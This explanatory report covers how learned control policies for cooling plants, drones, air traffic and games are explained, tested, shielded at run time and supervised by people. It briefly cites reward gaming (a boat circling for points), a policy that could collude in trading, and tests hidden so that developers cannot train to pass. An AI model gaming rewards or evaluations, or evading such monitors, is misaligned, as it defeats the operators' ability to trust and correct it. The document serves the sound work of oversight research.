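These tests show that a plausible explanation drawn from a saliency map still needs checking. They covered one training method and two games, so they don't show that every such explanation is false. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and then changing the game to test them.

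For policies that act on numbers rather than images, as in industrial plants and markets, researchers use methods such as LIME and SHAP. To explain the action at 14:05, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the readings, runs the policy on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in the sum show how strongly each reading influenced the action. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide credit for the action among the readings. Saulières lists uses in traffic lights, heating and cooling, and emergency control of power grids.

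Both methods can create combinations that no real plant would produce, such as full server load with almost no heat. Atrey and colleagues raise a similar objection to blurring parts of a game screen, because the network's response to an impossible picture may mean little.

### Which part of the reward did the action serve?

*Reward decomposition* explains an action by what the policy expects to gain from it. The designers split the reward into parts that people understand and train a separate value estimate for each. An engineer can then compare the chosen action with an alternative, part by part. With invented numbers for the second chiller:

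| Action | Electricity | Temperature | Wear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the second chiller | −3 | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| Keep running one chiller | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −3 | +5 | −1 | +1 |

The policy started the chiller because the predicted benefit for temperature outweighed the extra electricity and wear. A shorter explanation lists only the advantages needed to outweigh the drawbacks, in this case temperature alone. An operator could read that in a few seconds and could object that the temperature sensor is faulty.

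Designers have to plan for this in advance, because a policy trained on a single total reward has no separate estimates to display. The explanation also can't include anything the reward left out. For the boat that circled a lagoon collecting points, it would correctly show that the policy's estimate of points was higher for the targets. The estimates may also be wrong, as KataGo's were just before it lost its ring of stones.

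### What would have changed the action?

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a similar situation in which the policy would have acted differently. For example, the second chiller would have stayed off if the outdoor temperature had been below 17 °C. People often ask for this kind of explanation, since when they ask why a policy did something, they usually mean why it did that instead of what they expected.

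When the input is an image, researchers have to generate the alternative situation, and this can go wrong. Saulières shows an example from Ms Pac-Man in which one method was meant to produce a screen where the policy would go left instead of right, but the screen it produced didn't have Ms Pac-Man on it. A later method left her partly visible.

A frozen policy that uses numerical readings is much easier to explain. An engineer can change the temperature in the log, run the policy again, and see whether the action changes. This tests the policy directly rather than through a surrogate. The engineer still has to choose changes that could really happen, and changing only one reading may mislead if several readings together caused the action.

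Other counterfactual methods replace an action and compare the sequences that follow. Saulières found only six works of this type. These methods answer a different question, because the result depends on how the plant would have responded as well as on the policy. An investigator who wants to know whether another action would have prevented an accident needs a good simulator, since its errors limit how accurate the answer can be.

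### Which episodes should people watch?

A policy that makes 288 decisions a day makes more than 8,600 a month, and no one will review them all. A *policy summary* shows only a few. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS finds the states where the choice of action matters most, according to the policy's own value estimates, and shows each one with what happened before and after it. A variant also selects for diversity, so that the summary doesn't repeat similar events.

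This is a sensible way to introduce a policy to a new operator, or to choose episodes for a monthly review. Its weakness is that it relies on the policy's own estimates, so if those are bad, the selection will be bad too. If KataGo's estimates show no danger to its ring of stones, all its moves will be rated equally safe, and the summary may leave out the position that most needed attention. Reviewers could add episodes chosen by an independent measure, such as those where a temperature came close to its limit.

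### Do explanations help people?

Of the 238 papers in the survey that deal directly with explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 include a user study. Such a study could measure whether people like an explanation, say they understand the policy better, predict its next action more accurately, or intervene at better moments. Only improvement on the last two would show that someone can supervise the policy better, and a persuasive explanation of a bad action could make supervision worse.

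Researchers could test whether explanations help control-room operators by showing them recorded situations, giving explanations to half of the operators, and asking all of them to predict the policy's next action and decide whether to stop it. Some recordings would contain real faults, and others would contain actions that only look like faults, such as the 47 °F setting that compensated for a badly calibrated thermometer. If the explanations worked, operators who received them would stop more of the faulty actions without stopping more of the good ones.

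### Chess knowledge inside AlphaZero

The methods above mostly study a policy from outside, but researchers have also looked inside AlphaZero's network, which learned chess entirely by self-play. *Probing* tests whether a network holds a particular piece of information. Researchers feed the network many positions, record its *activations* (the numbers its internal layers compute), and train a simple model to predict a human concept, such as king safety, from those numbers.

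*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that probes could detect many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it to choose a move.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) strengthened the activations associated with known chess themes in AlphaZero's network to test whether those themes influence its moves. The network then solved more puzzles on those themes, which is evidence that they do.

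They also searched for concepts that people don't already have:

1. They collected positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because these probably required advanced knowledge.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected.
3. They looked for a list of weights v, with as few large entries as possible, for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred line and z⁻ for those in a rejected line, so v picks out something that the preferred line has more of.
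4. They trained an earlier version of the network on positions that illustrated each concept, and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, from which the number of puzzles follows:

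| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All the grandmasters improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Schut and colleagues had compared the student network with one trained on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so practice or easier puzzles in the second set could explain part of the gain. The result is encouraging, but 52 puzzles are too few to show how well people can learn such concepts.

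The concepts have no names. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move that would weaken the opponent's position. The plan was to then retreat the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The researchers describe the concept behind this and similar puzzles as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. This description is their interpretation, and it deserves the same caution as one based on a saliency map.

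For oversight, the effort of learning a policy's concepts may matter more than the improvement it brings. Some of the best players in the world studied the examples in detail and then chose AlphaZero's move in 24 of 52 new puzzles. An operator on shift can't be expected to learn a policy's own concepts this way, though the engineers who develop it might.

### Does the network plan ahead?

AlphaZero plans by explicitly searching future moves, so an investigator can read the search records to see which continuation it predicted and which alternatives it rejected. The building controller that Luo and colleagues tested also compares predicted results before it acts. It may choose an action because a rule excluded an alternative that looked better, or because it is deliberately experimenting, and a heat map of its neural networks would not show either reason.

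It is less clear whether a network plans without a search. The concepts that Schut and colleagues found distinguish good plans from bad ones, but this is only indirect evidence, because the search produced the future positions and the network evaluated them one at a time. To show planning inside the network, researchers would have to find a later move in its activations for the current position, alter that part, and see the first move change as a result.

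Saulières describes a method that trains a *belief map* alongside a policy to show which states the policy is likely to reach. For a simulated taxi, the map colours the squares the taxi is likely to reach. This could help an operator notice early that a policy is heading somewhere bad, whether or not the policy calculates a route internally. But the forecast doesn't prove that the policy chose its action in order to get there.

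### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Suitable method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy do in general? | A readable policy, or a surrogate tree | Why training produced those rules; for a surrogate, whether it is right in rare states |
| Which readings influenced this action? | Saliency maps, LIME or SHAP | How the policy used them |
| What did the policy expect to gain? | Reward decomposition | Whether the estimate was right and the reward complete |
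| What would have changed the action? | Running the policy again with altered readings | Whether a different action would have prevented harm |
| Which episodes deserve attention? | Policy summaries | Dangers that the policy's own estimates miss |
| What information does the network contain? | Probes and concept discovery | Whether it used that information for this action |

An investigator with a frozen policy and a complete log should probably begin by rerunning the policy with altered readings. Another expert can repeat the test and get the same result, which helps considerably when a company disputes the findings. An operator with eight minutes to decide would get more from a reward decomposition, if someone built one into the policy before deployment.

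## How is a policy tested before use and kept within limits while it runs?

Engineers can test a policy and restrict its actions even if nobody can explain how it chooses them. Before use, they can run it many times in a simulator, search for conditions in which it fails, or ask experts to grade it. While it runs, a separate component can check each action and block any that might break a safety limit. Tests may miss failures in conditions unlike those tested, and safety limits cover only the harms that somebody anticipated.

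### Why a good average can hide danger

Average reward is the easiest test result to report, but it is weak evidence of safety. The reward may leave out something people care about, as it did for the boat that circled a lagoon for points. Even if the reward is complete, many small gains can outweigh a rare disaster in the average. Suppose a cooling policy saves €100 a day, but on one day in 1,000 it overheats a server room and causes €50,000 of damage. It still saves €50 a day on average, and a 100-day test would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem.

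A policy can also meet its requirements on average but miss them in particular situations. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to drive a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo. In 500 missions with random starting positions, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time, collided 5.4% of the time and spent an average of 15.5 steps in the zones. But in 250 missions that began close to the obstacle, it missed two of the three requirements, reaching the goal only 57.6% of the time and averaging 23.5 steps in the zones.

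Under their method, an independent team plans these final tests and doesn't show the developers the plan, so the developers can't train the policy to pass. The drop to 57.6% could be chance, since 250 missions leave a margin of about six percentage points either way. The time in the zones is more worrying, because the requirement seems to apply to every mission but the researchers compared it with an average. An average of 15.5 steps could include many missions that went over 20, so the policy may have broken this requirement in the ordinary tests as well.

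### How many clean trials are enough?

If a policy fails in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 3,000 trials produce no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a worse policy would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The shortcut is the *rule of three*: after n clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For very small numbers of trials, the full formula is more accurate:

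| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1 in 1,000 bound from 3,000 to about 4,700.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on what counts as a trial. For a cooling policy that makes 288 decisions a day, one bad decision in 1,000 would mean one every three or four days. If each trial is a whole day, 3,000 trials take more than eight years, so engineers need a simulator to gather this kind of evidence.

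The trials must also be independent. A cooling policy makes 3,000 decisions in about ten and a half days, but those decisions share the same weather, equipment and probably faults, so they might amount to only a few independent trials. The bound applies only to the conditions tested. Three thousand simulated summer days without a failure don't show how the policy would handle a pump failure in January. Similarly, years of ordinary games did not expose KataGo's weakness to the ring attack.

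### Looking for the dangerous conditions

Repeating the same trials won't reveal a danger that depends on conditions they left out, so safety engineers also search for such conditions deliberately. One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, which treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of component failures. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then map how the system is controlled and work out how each control action could be unsafe, whether because it is missing when needed, taken when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or too short or too long.

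In a conventional drone, navigation and obstacle avoidance are separate modules that analysts can examine one at a time. A learned policy may do everything in one network. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the task into phases, and analysts test the whole policy in each phase. They vary conditions such as wind, sensor noise and delays to find those that lead to unsafe actions. Then they restrict the policy to conditions it can handle, or change its training and repeat the analysis.

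They demonstrated this on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. To test the obstacle-avoidance phase, they flew it past a tree 20 times at each wind speed. It succeeded every time in still air and at 2.25 metres per second, 19 times at 4.5, 11 at 9 and 8 at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded 18 times. Testing it only with a single tree in still air would not have revealed these failures.

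Even in calm air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, although it always reached the other side. An earlier slide presentation, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), reports that the drone kept the minimum separation in that test. The paper and the slides can't both be right if they describe the same flights.

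Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy with obstacles like those in training and wind up to 4.5 metres per second, but their evidence is too limited to support this. Twenty flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and one failure in 20 with a rate of up to about 22%. The tests are much better evidence that wind is a problem than that the drone is safe without it. The researchers accept that the method can miss rare cases and depends on the simulator and on experts dividing the task sensibly.

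### An exam for air-traffic agents

Experts can also judge a policy by the standards they apply to people. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment for software adapted from the five-month basic course for trainee controllers. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air-traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, developed it. Developers can use about 30 simulated exercises for practice, but they cannot see the exam exercises in advance. During the exam, the software controls traffic in three half-hour simulations while instructors watch and grade its safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A separate assessor reads their reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory.

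The project has tested two programs this way, and neither is a learned policy. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with controllers, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any area. In August, after revisions, Hawk passed in every area except safety.

Both programs always kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as the rules require. They failed on safety because controllers must also *ensure* separation, by giving instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no more. In comments on Hawk, the assessor listed six failures to do this and one unsafe instruction. Both programs would have received a perfect safety score on a test that counted only actual losses of separation.

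An exam like this is better at finding poor technique than at measuring rare failures. Three clean runs would leave a possible failure rate of up to 63% per run, and instructors would need 1,500 hours to watch 3,000 half-hour runs. The grades also involve judgement. When at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. They were about as consistent when grading software as when grading trainees.

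The simulator is another source of error. Carvell and colleagues compared it with the college's own simulators and found average differences of about a quarter of a nautical mile or less in horizontal position and under 40 feet in height. This suggests that the exercises were reproduced fairly accurately, but it only compares one simulator with another. The project planned a more realistic trial for 2026, which Karp and Iannotta described in *Aerospace America*. An agent would receive live traffic data but send its instructions only to simulated aircraft. This kind of *shadow* trial tests software on real inputs without risk to passengers. However, the real aircraft don't follow the software's instructions, so the simulator still has to predict what would have happened if they had.

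The project also has a learned policy, at an earlier stage. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained it with one or two aircraft at a time in an invented sector. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of a possible future trial, claims that the learned policy has already completed the assessment. A later passage mentions only rule-based and optimisation-based agents as having taken it, and includes the question of whether the learned policy should. The published results support the later passage.

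### Proofs about small policies

*Formal verification* aims to prove that a policy meets a requirement in every state within a defined range, not just in a sample of them. This is fairly easy for a small decision tree. To prove that a tree never turns off all the chillers when the room is above 26°C, a program finds every path that ends in "all off" and checks whether the tree could take that path at a temperature above 26°C. Even a tree with several hundred questions has few enough paths for a computer to check them all.

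Neural networks are much harder to verify. A common type of unit outputs zero below a threshold and a steadily rising value above it. The arithmetic is simple for any one combination of units above and below their thresholds, but each added unit doubles the number of possible combinations. The air-traffic policy in the case study is tiny by modern standards, with two layers of 64 units, yet it has up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Verification software can rule out large groups of combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

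A proof about one action also doesn't show that a room will never overheat. To show that, a verifier must combine the policy with a model of the physical system and follow every possible result through many steps. For these reasons, engineers usually verify something simpler than the real system, such as a decision tree that approximates the policy, but the proof is useful only if they then use the tree as the controller.

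Imrie and colleagues simplified the vehicle's behaviour instead. They reduced its situation to four things: its progress, its remaining energy, and its distances from the obstacle and from the dangerous zones. They estimated the chance of moving from each situation to the next from 5,000 simulated missions, then used software to calculate the overall results exactly from those estimates. The results were a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal, a 5.8% chance of collision and 17.5 steps in the dangerous zones, which met all three requirements. The calculation did not reveal the weakness near the obstacle because it averaged over the same random starting positions as the ordinary tests.

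### Checking each action while the policy runs

Instead of proving in advance that every action will be safe, engineers can check each one just before it takes effect. *Run-time assurance* is the general name for monitoring a controller during operation and stepping in before it breaks a safety limit. Google's checks on each cooling action are one example. In a *shield*, the process goes like this:

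1. The policy reads the sensors and proposes an action.
2. The shield uses a model of the plant to predict the range of possible results.
3. If the whole range is safe, the action goes ahead.
4. If any part of it is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe action, usually the one closest to the proposal. Some designs hand control to a fallback controller instead.
5. The system records the proposal, the prediction and the final action, so that engineers can see how often the shield stepped in.

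Suppose a server room must stay at or below 27°C, and the policy proposes to save electricity by slowing the fans. The model predicts that this will warm the room by 1.0°C over the next step, give or take 0.4°C. If the room is at 25.5°C, the predicted range is 26.1°C to 26.9°C, so the shield allows the action. If the room is at 26.0°C, the range is 26.6°C to 27.4°C, so the shield blocks the action, even though the most likely result, 27.0°C, is within the limit.

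This check looks only one step ahead, which may not be enough. Suppose the room starts at 25.5°C, the shield allows the slower fans, and the temperature reaches 26.9°C. The strongest response is to start another chiller, but the room could warm by another 0.3°C before the chiller takes effect. The room could then overheat, reaching 27.2°C whatever the system does, even though every action passed the check.

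To prevent this, the shield must allow an action only if a safe action will still be available afterward. Engineers define a safe set S of states that respect the limit and from which at least one action is certain to keep the system in S. The shield then permits an action only if every predicted next state is in S. In the example, while the extra chiller is off, the room must stay at or below 26.7°C to leave time for the chiller to start. The shield can therefore allow the slower fans only up to 25.3°C, because 25.3 + 1.4 = 26.7. At 25.5°C, it now blocks the slower fans, which it allowed before.

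The air-traffic examiners applied the same principle when they required instructions that would keep aircraft apart without further help. A shield cautious enough to allow for slow chillers and uncertain predictions will also block some actions that would have been fine, so the plant will use more electricity.

### Learning to cool a data centre safely

A policy that learns while it controls real equipment most needs protection against unsafe actions, because it has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested several ways to keep a simulated data centre within a 32°C limit. The most common method reduces the policy's reward when the room gets too hot, so the policy must overheat the room many times before it learns not to.

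Their own method, Safari, first trains the policy to imitate a conventional controller, using old operating records. The policy then starts to learn by trial and error, and a shield corrects its actions every 15 minutes. If a is the policy's action, the shield looks for the corrected action a′ that solves

minimize ‖a′ − a‖² subject to h(a′) ≤ 32°C

where h(a′) is the predicted temperature. In other words, it makes the smallest change that should keep the room within the limit.

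The prediction comes from the physics of heat and airflow. This matters because the old records contain only safe operation, and a neural network trained on them predicted badly in hot conditions they didn't include. The physical model's average error was below 0.9°C, even when the test included unsafe conditions.

Wang and colleagues then ran the methods with workload data from a real data centre with 4,000 servers:

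| Method | Average power | Times above the limit | Median excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 110.7 kW | Not reported | Not reported |
| Penalty in the reward | 79.5 kW | 3,446 | 4.5°C |
| Safari | 81.3 kW | 42 | 0.7°C |
| Safari, assuming the fastest past rise in server load | 82.2 kW | 18 | 0.3°C |

The most cautious version cut violations by more than 99% compared with the penalty and used only about 3% more power, still roughly a quarter less than the conventional controller. This is a good tradeoff, but the result comes entirely from simulation, and the test repeated just two days of workload data.

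The remaining 18 violations show that a shield's reliability depends on the accuracy of its predictions. Wang and colleagues explain that they can't guarantee the room will never overheat, because server load changes unpredictably. Their shield also compared a single predicted temperature with the limit, without a margin like the 0.4°C in the earlier example. Since the model's average error could be close to a degree, some small violations were almost inevitable. The researchers suggest a standby cooling unit as a final safeguard.

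In another test, with a simpler workload, a fallback controller turned the cooling to maximum whenever the room exceeded the limit. The room still overheated hundreds of times in 50 days, compared with five times with Safari. But this fallback acted only after the limit had been broken. One that took over at the edge of the safe set would probably have done much better.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

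A shield checks whether an action looks dangerous. Another type of monitor, an *out-of-distribution detector*, checks whether the situation resembles those in the policy's training data. The simplest version compares each sensor reading with its range in that data. This can miss new combinations of familiar readings, such as a heavy server load on a cold night. Better detectors measure how far the whole set of readings is from the nearest training examples, or how much the predictions of several networks differ.

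The air-traffic case study proposes combining such a detector with two signals from the policy itself: a sudden drop in its expected return, and how evenly it spreads probability across actions. If these signals cross a threshold, controllers would pay closer attention or go back to manual control. According to the case study, a low expected return doesn't necessarily mean the policy will fail. It is worse for an alarm to miss a real failure, as one based on confidence would have done when KataGo fell for the ring attack.

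False alarms are the main drawback of detecting unfamiliar situations. Suppose a cooling policy makes 8,640 decisions in a month, one of them in an unfamiliar situation. A detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar situations and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones would raise about 86 false alarms a month and, in most months, one real one. If every alarm hands control to the fallback controller, the plant needlessly loses some of its savings nearly three times a day. If every alarm calls an operator, the operator will soon expect alarms to be false.

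Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more situations that really are unfamiliar. They can also match the response to the strength of the signal, for example by narrowing the permitted range of settings after a weak alarm and switching to the fallback controller after a strong one. The case study does not measure either kind of error for the signals it proposes, so anyone who wanted to use them would have to measure both first. False alarms are easy to measure by running the detector on records of ordinary operation. To measure missed detections, engineers have to invent unfamiliar situations, which may not resemble the ones that eventually occur.

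### Testing again after retraining

Retraining produces a new policy, and earlier test results don't automatically apply to it. For example, after the drone's developers added wind to its training, its success rate in the windy test rose from 55% to 95%, according to the slides by Senczyszyn and colleagues. But the slides don't give the number of flights, or the new results for calm air and clusters of trees. A policy that learns to fly in wind may get worse at something else, so engineers need to repeat the old tests as well as the one that led to the retraining.

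They also need new tests, because a policy trained on its past failures may handle those cases and still fail on variations of them, as KataGo did. A hidden test also becomes less useful when it is repeated. After the January assessment, Hawk's developers received detailed comments on its mistakes and changed its rules. If the August assessment used the same three exercises, part of Hawk's improvement may be specific to those exercises.

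A policy that learns continuously changes faster than anyone can repeat 3,000 trials, which is a strong reason to keep the shield separate and fixed. The shield's protection doesn't depend on how the policy chooses actions, so engineers don't have to verify the shield again each time the policy changes. They still have to check it when the plant changes, because a worn pump or an extra row of servers can make its predictions wrong.

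### What limits cannot catch

A shield enforces only the rules that people give it, so a temperature limit won't stop a policy from wearing out a chiller. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that shields struggle with behaviour that their designers didn't anticipate. Some harms also arise from a series of actions rather than any single one. Every order from a trading policy could stay within its size and price limits while the overall pattern of orders supports collusion with a competitor.

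The shield's model may also be wrong. If slowing the fans actually warms the room by 1.0°C, give or take 0.8°C, a room at 25.5°C could reach 27.3°C after an action that the one-step check approved. Engineers can detect such errors by comparing each prediction with the temperature measured afterward, and can widen the margin when the errors grow.

A faulty sensor is harder to deal with because it can corrupt the comparison too. If a thermometer sticks at 24°C, the policy and the shield will act as if the room is cool, and the log will record it as cool, while the servers overheat. More sophisticated software may not help if it reads the same thermometer, but a second thermometer wired to a simple switch that turns the cooling to maximum probably would.

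## Can a person step in before harm is done?

A person can prevent harm from a learned policy only by noticing a problem, understanding it, choosing a response and carrying it out before the harm occurs. In a cooling plant there is often time, because rooms warm up slowly. On a stock exchange or a fusion machine there usually isn't, so an automatic control has to act first. Even when there is time, people who have watched a reliable system for months may notice a fault late and take over badly.

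### The time budget

The condition is a simple sum:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time until harm

The time needed to act includes the time the equipment takes to respond. In an invented example, a chiller stops and a server room at 24°C warms by half a degree a minute, reaching its 32°C limit after 16 minutes. An alarm sounds after 3 minutes. The operator needs 5 minutes to work out what has happened, 1 to decide and 1 to start another chiller, which takes 4 minutes to have an effect. The total is 14 minutes, which leaves 2 to spare. Without the alarm, an operator who checks the temperature every 15 minutes might not find the fault until 1 minute before the room reaches its limit. A policy that acts every five minutes will also make two or three more decisions during those 14 minutes, so the plant keeps changing while the operator tries to understand it.

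Whether a person can step in before harm is done depends more on how fast the harm develops than on how fast the controller acts. Nobody can veto each action of a controller that acts 10,000 times a second, because it takes 20,000 actions in the two seconds a person might need to react to an alarm. But if it controls a large furnace, people may still have several minutes to intervene, because the furnace heats up slowly. A policy that acts only every five minutes could wreck a pump with one command. Engineers therefore need to work out how much time people have to prevent each kind of harm.

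Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on factories, power stations and aircraft, matched the response to the time available:

| Time before harm | Response |
|---|---|
| A few seconds, with no warning | A reliable automatic system; if none is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the process |
| Somewhat longer | An operator who has practised the response on a realistic simulator until it is automatic, with machines doing any steps the operator has no time for |
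| Several minutes | An operator who first works out what is happening |

### Four conditions, tried on a plant operator

Having enough time is not sufficient. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The operators of the distillation column at Yokkaichi, who phoned to ask whether they could stop the policy, make a good test case:

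- *Causal power* means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The operators had this, since they could return the column to conventional control. A broken stop button would give them only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would help. This was probably the operators' weak point, since they may not have been able to tell an unusual valve movement from a fault.
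- *Self-control* means being able to choose any available course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. The operators who phoned were clearly attentive, but the trial lasted only 35 days. Years of uneventful night shifts would be a harder test.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce risk while giving due weight to other interests. Nothing suggests that the operators lacked these. A company could weaken them, for example by paying bonuses for energy savings, which would give operators a reason to leave a doubtful policy running.

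Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, which affects who deserves blame when supervision fails. Their argument is conceptual, and they deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough. A company could easily meet all four conditions on paper. It would learn more by triggering an unannounced fault in a simulator and timing the operators' response.

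People may watch a system more closely if they know they must justify their conduct. But if they have to write a report every time they override it, they may leave it running when they should stop it.

The options people have may also affect how they see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on supervising drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These self-reports don't show that a real choice makes anyone faster or more accurate, but they suggest that a company can't expect someone to feel in charge if their role is only nominal.

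### Watching for something that rarely happens

Companies automate a process because a machine does it better than people, and then ask people to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge calls this an irony of automation. She cites vigilance studies going back to 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour, far less than an eight-hour night shift. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

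An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Good control can also hide a fault. If a filter slowly clogs, a policy may keep the temperature steady by running the pump faster, so the temperature will not reveal the fault until the pump reaches full speed. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems also monitor for unusual control movements like this. Here, an alarm on pump speed would sound long before one on temperature.

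More alarms don't always help, because people can miss an important one among many. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, are trying to solve this with reinforcement learning. In their scenario, one person watches four delivery drones with eight readings each, 32 in total. A learned policy chooses which readings to highlight on the screen, and its reward at each step is

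R = −Σ w · |actual value − value the person believes| − H · (number of highlights)

The weight w is 100 for a reading that shows whether a rotor works (1) or not (0), and 1 for the distance to the drone's destination. The penalty H for each highlight is 500. An unnoticed rotor failure adds a penalty of 100 points per step, so highlighting it for one step is worthwhile only if the person would otherwise miss it for more than five steps.

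Klößner and colleagues trained the policy on simulated people. A model of eye movements predicts where the person will look next, and the simulation assumes that a person who looks at a reading knows its value. In one episode, a drone met dangerous wind just as its rotor recovered. The policy highlighted the rotor, and the simulated person looked at the wind speed and then the rotor. After that, the policy removed the highlight. In other episodes, the policy failed to highlight readings when a highlight would probably have helped.

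The researchers describe these results as preliminary and plan to test the approach on real users. If it works, it would help with noticing, the first item in the time budget. But it also makes the supervisor depend on a second learned policy, whose reward can leave something out too. People sometimes look at a number without taking it in, and the simulation doesn't account for that.

### Taking over without practice

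Suppose a learned policy needs a person's help twice a year. A plant with three shifts a day has 1,095 shifts a year, so an operator who works 220 of them will need to help about once every two and a half years.

Bainbridge notes that manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched a process for a long time may perform like a beginner. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. These repeated corrections also make the fault harder to diagnose, because the operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the plant or from their own last correction.

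A person who steps in also lacks knowledge of the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. In the server room above, that preparation alone would take nearly all of the 16 minutes, if not longer. She also worried that later supervisors of an automated plant may never have run it by hand, as the first ones had.

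Her paper is mainly a review and an argument, so it doesn't measure how much slower a takeover becomes. Recent evidence about software agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks such as writing code, is consistent with her argument. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one step after another stop paying close attention. It also cites experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. It is a position paper, and an agent that writes text and code is very different from a policy that sets valves. But approval fatigue could also affect a person who approves 288 numerical settings a day, since that work is hardly more engaging than approving code.

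The most direct remedy is practice. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't feasible. Manual practice may reduce the policy's savings only slightly. At Yokkaichi, the policy used 40% less steam than manual control. Half an hour of manual control in an eight-hour shift is about 6% of the time, so the saving would fall to about 37.5%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors and training them to recognize fatigue. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, recommends giving supervisors stimulating tasks and autonomy, which should help them stay attentive.

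Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the variability of human performance, which designers often treat as a liability, is an asset that common safety measures depend on. A drill that only tests whether operators follow the manual would not test their ability to handle situations outside it, which is the main reason for keeping them.

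Control rooms can also give people more time. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) describes a proposed assistant for power grids that would alert operators in advance when its confidence in its actions is low. The alert helps only if confidence falls before things go wrong, and KataGo's estimates show that it may not. The paper also describes GridOptions, a tool already in use in a grid control room, which presents evidence for and against several options. Operators have to think about the situation to compare the options, which they could avoid if they were given a single recommendation to accept.

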